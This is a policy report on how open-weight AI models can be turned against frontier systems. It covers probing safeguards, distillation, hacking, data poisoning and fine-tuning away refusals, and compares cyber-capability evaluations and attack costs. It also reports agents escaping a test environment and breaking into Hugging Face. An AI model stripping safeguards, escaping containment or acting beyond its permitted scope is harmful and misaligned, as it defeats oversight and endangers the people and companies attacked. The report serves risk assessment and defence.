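# Using open-weight AI models against frontier AI systems: routes of attack, evidence and defences

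## Open-weight models, frontier systems and the routes of attack

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on servers its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The most capable models have mostly been closed, with the best open ones some months behind. People can use these open models against more capable closed ones: to find holes in their safeguards, do work they refuse, reproduce their abilities, attack the companies that run them, or take those companies' customers.

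### What publishing the weights changes

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a set of files, and anyone who holds them has the model's abilities without paying for the training again.

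"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Many also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but licences do little to stop people who are willing to break them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited.

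The developer of a closed model can monitor what users ask, ban accounts, tighten filters and withdraw the model. When outside evaluators found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later the same year. Users were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and OpenAI could not recall those copies. Deleting a model from a hosting site deters casual users, but downloaded copies keep working. Because copies also cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter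 of shared international interest.

When people run an open-weight model privately, its developer cannot see how they use it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) reviews the usual security measures and concludes that rate limits, access controls, watermarks and monitoring all stop working once users run the model themselves. Investigators then struggle to trace an attack to any particular model.

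Anyone who holds a copy of the model can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. This needs far fewer resources than the original training. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write better medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing harmful requests. The holder can also see the weights and every intermediate value the model computes while producing an answer, whereas a customer of a closed model sees only what the interface returns.

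In practice, the distinction between open and closed models is a little less sharp than this. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through the API, and researchers have overridden safety training that way too. The largest open models also need substantial hardware and skilled staff. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that misuse of these models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. That conclusion shouldn't be relied on too heavily, mainly because, as the paper also points out, one competent team can strip the safeguards from a model and post the result for ordinary users to download.

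### The parts of a frontier system

A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with its safeguards, the interface people use and the company infrastructure that runs it. Each part is a separate target for an attacker.

The model itself is worth copying or stealing. An attacker who gains access to it during training may also be able to corrupt it.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse, including training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), account monitoring, bans, and limits on who gets access. Developers combine these measures because none is reliable alone, but even the combination can fail. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. A jailbreak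 is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold.

The interface handles accounts, payments and usage limits, so it attracts fake accounts and resold access. Increasingly, it also connects the model to tools such as a browser or a code editor. A model that carries out tasks with these tools is called an AI agent, and it reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in this material to redirect the agent. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), attributes the weakness to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel and have no reliable way to tell them apart.

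Vulnerability to injection attacks varies widely between models. The AI safety company Gray Swan tested current models with up to 15 injection attacks each. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the attacks compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These were the lowest and highest rates, but Gray Swan also found open models generally more vulnerable.

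The company behind the interface relies on data centres, staff accounts, stores of training data and third-party software. An intruder who gets into these can bypass the model's safeguards altogether.

### Who attacks, and with what

Four kinds of attacker recur in this subject: individuals, criminal groups, rival developers and states. They differ in money, skill, staff and patience, and AI developers are often vague about which they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Magic, which develops coding models, describes a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies say only that the attacker is "well-resourced", while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. The paper adds that major open-weight developers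 such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such descriptions, although they cannot correct a model after releasing it.

The vagueness matters because a test that rules out danger from one attacker may be little evidence about the danger from another. The research organisation RAND offers a more usable scale of attackers, which Zhang summarises. Its second tier is a single person proficient in information security who has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. The fifth tier is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable state-level institutions.

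A threat model is a structured description of an attack. The one used from here on covers the attacker, their access, their goal and the capability the attack requires. For access, this report uses NIST's categories, in which an attacker may be able to send queries to a model, influence its training data, alter outside material that it reads, or control the model itself. Most cases here involve two models, and the attacker has full control of the open one but often only a customer's access to the closed one. Capability here mainly means what the open model can do, since the attacker's own skill and money are part of the description of the attacker.

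Take a rival developer that wants to copy a coding model.

The attacker is a company with engineers, computing power, a decent model of its own and months to work. It controls its own model completely but can only send queries to the target, and if the target's developer bars it as a customer, it needs accounts under other names. It wants a model that writes code nearly as well as the target and costs less to offer. It does not need the target's weights, and queries would be a poor way to get them. NIST cites work showing that an attacker cannot extract a model exactly but can build a different one that performs similarly. The company uses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Its own model can be weaker than the target, but it must be good enough to learn from long, worked programming answers.

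Anthropic has alleged a case close to this one. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a plausible number for someone who programs with an AI assistant every day. Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million of the exchanges, and The Hacker News (2026) lists coding and tool use among Moonshot's targets. The attribution rests on Anthropic's own reading of account metadata and IP addresses.

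Filling in the four parts also shows where a defender can act. Anthropic can make access harder and reduce how much a customer learns from each answer, but it can't do anything about the rival's engineers or hardware. A small criminal group with the same accounts couldn't copy the model because it has no training operation. Its likely goal would be to get help with a crime.

### Six routes

1. Probing safeguards. The attacker practises on an open model, with nobody watching and the internals in full view, then tries the results on a closed one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes this among the risks of open weights, since similar models may have similar flaws.

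2. Supplying what a frontier model refuses. The attacker divides a harmful project, gives the frontier model the difficult parts that look innocent, and gives the remainder to an open model that no longer refuses anything.

3. Copying abilities. A developer distils a stronger model into its own, as in the example above. If it then publishes the weights, everyone gets the copied ability, and the original developer's monitoring and bans do not come with it.

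4. Hacking. An open model helps to find weaknesses in computer networks and break in, whether a person directs each step or the model works as an agent. When the victim is an AI company, the loot could include the weights of a closed model, which a thief could run without any of the outside safeguards.

5. Corrupting data or components. Developers gather training text from the public web and build on models and software that other people publish. An attacker can plant material in any of these so that the finished system misbehaves. An open model can write the planted text in bulk, and a tampered open model can itself be the bad component.

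6. Competing on price. Nobody has to break in anywhere or violate any terms. A cheaper model that does the job nearly as well draws customers away from the frontier developer, along with revenue that would have paid for research and safeguards.

Of the routes of attack, hacking requires the most capable open model. An attacker who relies on the model to run a whole operation against a well-defended company needs one close to the best available. A skilled attacker who wants help with only a few steps can use a less capable model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models are four to seven months behind the closed frontier in this field.

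To compete on price, open-weight models also need to nearly match frontier systems, but only on the tasks customers pay for, and much office work does not require a frontier model.

The other routes can work with a weaker model. For probing, similarity to the target probably matters more than strength. A model used to supply material that the frontier system refuses to produce has to handle only that part of the project, but a weak model will fail if that part is also the hardest. Distillation starts with a model that is behind the target. Planting corrupt data depends on putting it where the developer will collect it, and an attacker could write some of it by hand. A rule that covered only open models at the frontier would therefore mainly affect hacking and price competition, and would leave much of the rest unaffected.

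### What a restriction would cost

Restricting open weights would take benefits away from the many people who do not use them for attacks. Tse and colleagues group these benefits into transparency, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. Several of them work at Z.ai, which publishes the open-weight GLM models, so they are not neutral, but critics of open release accept most of these benefits.

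Some safety research is impossible without the weights, because it studies what happens inside a model. AISI warns about open models' hacking abilities but also uses open models for part of its work on transparency. An organisation with sensitive records can run an open model on its own machines without sending any data to an outside company, and no supplier can alter or retire that model. People who speak languages that large developers neglect can fine-tune an open model for themselves.

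Companies also use open-weight models to save money. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports the European bank Revolut's claim that its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. The same article reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones.

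There is much less evidence on economy-wide benefits. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute and had to argue from related fields, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. That makes the benefit plausible but doesn't measure it. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes the strongest case against restriction, arguing that the greater danger at present is that government will favour one kind of model and so damage innovation and liberty. This argument is convincing for the great majority of open models, which are nowhere near dangerous, but weaker for the few that approach the frontier, where being unable to recall or monitor a model matters most.

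The sources blur this distinction in places. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the claim that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, but the passage in that report covers only models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. For other models, the report discusses marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, and warns that a series of small additions can add up to a large one.

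Developers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For example, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened access through its API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

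## How far open-weight models trail the frontier in offensive capability

The lag is the time from a closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that performs as well on the same test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on a set of short hacking tasks, so the lag on those tasks was four months.

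Evaluators can measure a lag only for levels of ability that open models have already reached. For anything that only closed models can do, the lag is still growing. The lag in time also differs from the gap in scores on a given day. When the frontier moves quickly, an open model can be a few months behind and still score less than half as much as the best closed model. Some of the results below seem to contradict each other mainly because some are in months and others are in points.

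### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. For the first, it used 70 short tasks from its full set of 96 so that it could compare new models with older ones. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten, and eight require more than ten. The tasks cover finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites, and cryptography.

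Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. The match at the hardest level is the least certain result because it is based on eight tasks.

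The second kind of test used cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about where Opus 4.5 had, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier, so its lag on the range was longer than seven months. The headline figure therefore fits GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek V4-Pro.

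AISI previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably shrunk since then, but the newer estimate overlaps with this one and is based on two models. AISI also gives results from cyber ranges less weight than those from short tasks, because it has few ranges and because, when a model stalls, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the skill for a particular step or has lost track of a long plan.

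The ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI tested all the models under these conditions, so the conditions matter more for predictions about real networks than for the estimated lag. They may still make the lag look somewhat smaller, if open models make more mistakes that a defender would notice. However, AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It tested only cyber capabilities and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else.

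### Kimi K3 and the steps open models had not reached

Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. UK AISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes results on "The Last Ones" and on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University.

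ExploitBench tests how well a model can build exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a flaw. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, from triggering the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means running any program the attacker likes on the target.

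Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in none of 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the leading US models.

On the range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the strongest closed models had finished in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access.

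This finding is compatible with a lag of four to seven months, although it looks much worse for open models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. The July study measured how quickly open models reached the level from before those jumps, and AISI said it could not predict whether they would match the jumps as quickly. Kimi K3 showed that open models had not matched them by July.

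The joint evaluation was preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the institutes could run. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers, which would leave it weak in the areas where Anthropic blocks requests.

### Conflicting results for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to further training. GLM-5.3 became the strongest open model on most cyber tests, but evaluators disagree about how close it is to the frontier.

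The comparison most favourable to open-weight models comes from Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain a difference of six. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this test was between four and five months. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells a competing model and has argued for keeping such capabilities restricted.

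NIST, which has no model to sell, also estimates a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates a longer lag, finding that GLM-5.3 scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Epoch therefore places GLM-5.3 at roughly the level where the two government institutes had already placed GLM-5.2.

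The security firm Irregular found a wider gap on long attacks. Its scenarios imitate real incidents, and the model has to choose its own route and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had completed all 12. Those results came from separate evaluations with somewhat different tests.

Open models trail closed models by roughly half a year on these scenarios at the lowest threshold, solving a single one. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025 and that closed models began solving scenarios in early 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, was the first open model to solve one. How long open models will take to solve nearly all of the scenarios is unknown.

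### Why the estimates differ

The size of the gap probably depends most on the choice of tasks. Open models do best on short, well-defined problems and worst on long attacks, where one bad decision can waste all the earlier work. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but describes it as less reliable. The model often completed the opening stages of an attack and then failed to build on them.

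Vals AI found the same pattern in November 2026 with two simulated company networks. The easier test required the model to break into a network through a public website, and the harder one required it to compromise one company to reach another. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, met 81% of the objectives overall and DeepSeek met 73%. On the harder network, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek scored 21. If the overall figures are simple averages of the two networks, DeepSeek was slightly ahead on the easier one, with about 78% to GPT-6 Sol Daybreak's 75%.

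To convert these percentages into a time lag, Vals would need results showing when an older closed model first reached 73% on the same networks.

Aggregate scores depend on which benchmarks they include. Epoch combines about fifteen, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* says they mostly measure how well a model constructs exploits. Kimi K3 was weak at this. CAISI uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time. The method lets CAISI compare models that took partly different tests, but it reduces ability to a single number. A model that is good at puzzles and bad at long attacks gets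 a middling score that doesn't reflect its ability at either.

The lag also depends on the subject area. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model matches Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, which puts it four months behind the frontier, but overall it matches only GPT-5.2, which puts it six months behind. In May, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, compared with five on AISI's short cyber tasks.

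Token limits affect the results less visibly. Giving each model the same number of tokens ignores price. For the cost of one 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could buy about 7 billion tokens from DeepSeek. A tight limit also penalises models that need a lot of trial and error to succeed. CAISI allowed 300 messages per task on ExploitBench and about a million tokens, weighted by type, on its hacking puzzles. These limits are reasonable for comparing models, but a patient attacker would not keep to them.

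Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools, tracks its progress and prompts it to continue. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best such software raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over a basic version. Prompts affect scores too. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Its ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's assessment of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment published two weeks later. That 2.6-point difference is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

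Public benchmarks are a further problem because developers can train on them or on similar tasks. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and three closed models, given as percentages in the table, show why this is a concern.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles, public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
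| SWE-bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing reported bugs, and by 36 on a private test of translating whole programs between programming languages. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on the private test. Tuning to public tests is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are clustered near the maximum, which would shrink any gap, and the two tests involve different tasks.

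Irregular found that GLM-5.3 used code recalled from memory in about 80% of its successful runs on a test where models looked for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, Realtid reports. A model that remembers the original code can presumably spot the change by comparison. That wouldn't help an attacker looking for a flaw that was in the code from the beginning.

Memorisation can't explain every good result, however. The Israeli company A Security generated new web applications for its November test, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted vulnerabilities in every run, ahead of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run. Each application had 14 vulnerabilities, so the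 difference between 93% and 86% is one vulnerability. A Security also gave its agents leads to follow and included no Anthropic model in the comparison. The test is good evidence that open models are competitive at this kind of web hacking, but only weak evidence of how they compare with the best closed models.

Finally, an attacker may not be able to use the closed model in a comparison. AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the US models to measure their full ability, and Vals compared DeepSeek with a model available only to approved partners. This is the right way to measure how far open developers are behind. But an attacker choosing a tool would compare the open model with what a closed one will do for an ordinary customer, and for some offensive work the open model may already be better.

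### What an attack run costs

Any estimate of capability should include price, because an attacker has a budget and can try more than once. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on a range, at each developer's advertised prices, costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker gets about 12 runs with either Opus model, 22 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro.

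Because a cheaper run may also achieve less, AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28. In 2025, by contrast, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on cost as well as performance.

The later tests also found DeepSeek much cheaper than the closed models. In the Vals networks, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model, the-geek.ru reports. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed vulnerability, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. But GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model, so open-weight models are not always cheaper. A Security's figures exclude the cost of finding the leads.

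The advertised prices are for a hosted service. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring has to buy or rent enough hardware to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Running it privately for a handful of attacks could cost far more per run than the advertised prices, though the cost might get closer to them if the attacker kept the hardware busy.

### When many cheap attempts make up for a weaker model

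If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all fail.

Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, and the best closed model finished it in seven of ten. If those rates are accurate, 12 runs with Kimi K3 have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9^12) of at least one success, roughly the same as a single run with the closed model. The attacker spends less by using Kimi K3 if each run costs less than a twelfth of the price of a run with the closed model.

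With a price difference as large as DeepSeek's, even a very low success rate could be enough. A model that succeeds in one run out of 200 has about a 98.5% chance of at least one success in 840 runs, which cost about $1,000. For the same money, a model at $85 a run would have to succeed about 30% of the time to have the same chance. A ten-run evaluation would usually miss such a low rate, because a model with a 0.5% success rate fails all ten runs about 95% of the time.

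Repeated runs help only if p is greater than zero. If a model lacks the skill to get past a particular step, all 840 runs will stall there. GLM-5.2's runs on the range levelled off at around step 11, and Kimi K3 completed 41 ExploitBench tasks without achieving arbitrary code execution in any of them. Neither result proves that the true success rate is zero, but an attacker could spend a lot of money on more runs and still not succeed.

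There is also a middle case, where a model succeeds fairly often against some targets and never against others. If it succeeds 20% of the time on half of all networks and never on the rest, its average success rate is 10%, the same as Kimi K3's on the range. But the chance that at least one of 12 runs against a randomly chosen network succeeds is only about 47%, and no number of runs will raise it above 50%. Averages over a set of tasks therefore make repetition look more useful than it is against a particular target. A criminal who doesn't care which company gets hit can move on to an easier one, though.

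Attackers can also switch models when one gets stuck. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) ran DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.1 on ten simulated break-ins with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. DeepSeek was weaker overall, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two models together were more capable than GLM alone. Most evaluations test one model at a time, so they don't measure this combined capability.

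Repeated attempts are more useful when failures go unnoticed. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws can fail hundreds of times without anybody noticing, but hundreds of failed break-ins at the same company are likely to alert its defenders, who may then close the weakness that a later attempt would have found.

Results from AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, suggest that some differences between models are too large to overcome with repeated attempts. The range imitates a research company with hardened security and, unlike "The Last Ones", has no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A successful run typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

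GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alerts, one standard Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

An open model that trails GPT-5.6 Sol on long attacks would probably fail here too, however much was spent on it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the lag is four to seven months, the first open model with this ability would appear between January and April 2027. That projection assumes open developers will reproduce the latest advance as quickly as they matched Opus 4.6, and the mixed results for GLM-5.3 leave real doubt about that.

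### Biology

There is far less evidence on biology. The nonprofit SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When CAISI asked sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in greater detail, than the US models did. But CAISI was measuring willingness to answer and did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show whether GLM-5.2 lags in ability.

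The lag may also be less informative in biology than in hacking. Hackers compete with defenders who have their own AI models, so being six months behind can matter a great deal. In biology, it may matter more whether a model can help a non-expert through a dangerous procedure than how far it trails the best model.

AISI found that closed models first matched PhD-level biologists on open-ended questions in 2024. In a later study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Using other organisations' data, AISI estimated that open models generally trailed closed ones by four to eight months at the end of 2025. If biology follows that pattern, open models have already passed the 2024 level, but testing their accuracy directly would provide much better evidence.

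## What changes once an attacker holds the weights

Most of the tests described so far measured open-weight models roughly as their developers released them, but an attacker can change a model first. Removing its refusals is easy, and people do it routinely. Making it better at something dangerous is much harder, so the most promising defences try to leave attackers with no easier option than that.

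### Why refusals are easy to remove

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text and picks up most of its knowledge, including chemistry, biology and computer security. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous ones. This later training changes when the model answers but erases little of its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting Jain and colleagues (2023), who call the result of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around abilities that remain.

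An attacker can remove refusals without teaching the model anything new. A little further training or a direct edit to the weights is often enough. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably this works by subjecting 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering. It rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. A few trials with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters produced scores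 between 0.86 and 0.93.

The 90% condition matters because, without it, the fine-tuning that made one model, Qwen3-8B, most compliant also cut its general score from 59% to 18%. A model that badly damaged would probably be of little use to an attacker. The scores are strong evidence that the refusals are gone, but a convincing answer can be wrong even when the condition is met, so they are weak evidence that the advice would work.

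Refusals can also weaken by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the harmfulness scores too, so a clinic that trains a model on its medical notes could make it less safe. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss this kind of damage.

Removing refusals matters more as models improve, because a weak model gives weak answers even when it refuses nothing. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more when the model is larger.

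### Why adding ability is harder

To make a model better at a task, an attacker needs computing power and either training examples or a way to score the model's attempts. Someone also has to judge whether the answers are right, which in biology may take a specialist. Removing refusals requires much less data, expertise and computing power because the model already has the ability.

Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four groups that roughly follow this difference. Ordinary users do not modify weights and rely on tools and models others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain all of a model's weights and build software that lets the model work as an agent. The best-resourced attackers also have private data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's.

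Ordinary users can still benefit by downloading a model that a professional team has modified, although they have to trust the team not to have hidden anything else in it. Legitimate work can also help attackers. If a laboratory fine-tunes an open model to plan experiments and then publishes it, the published model may be better at skills that are useful for causing harm.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

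Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls their method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train the released model much further.

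The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high rewards. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a difficult science test.

For biology, OpenAI then trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to search the web while it worked, using a mixture of public, internal and artificial biology data. It mainly compared the result with o3, a leading closed model of the time. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models performed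 about equally on average.

Part of the improvement came from removing refusals. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. But the fine-tuned version still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a skill the researchers had targeted in training.

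The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though not by much. It was about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 on laboratory protocols. It scored roughly three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing on SecureBio's tests.

The researchers trained gpt-oss to hack using 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits or analyses a system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on these slightly, but within the margin of error, and it stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

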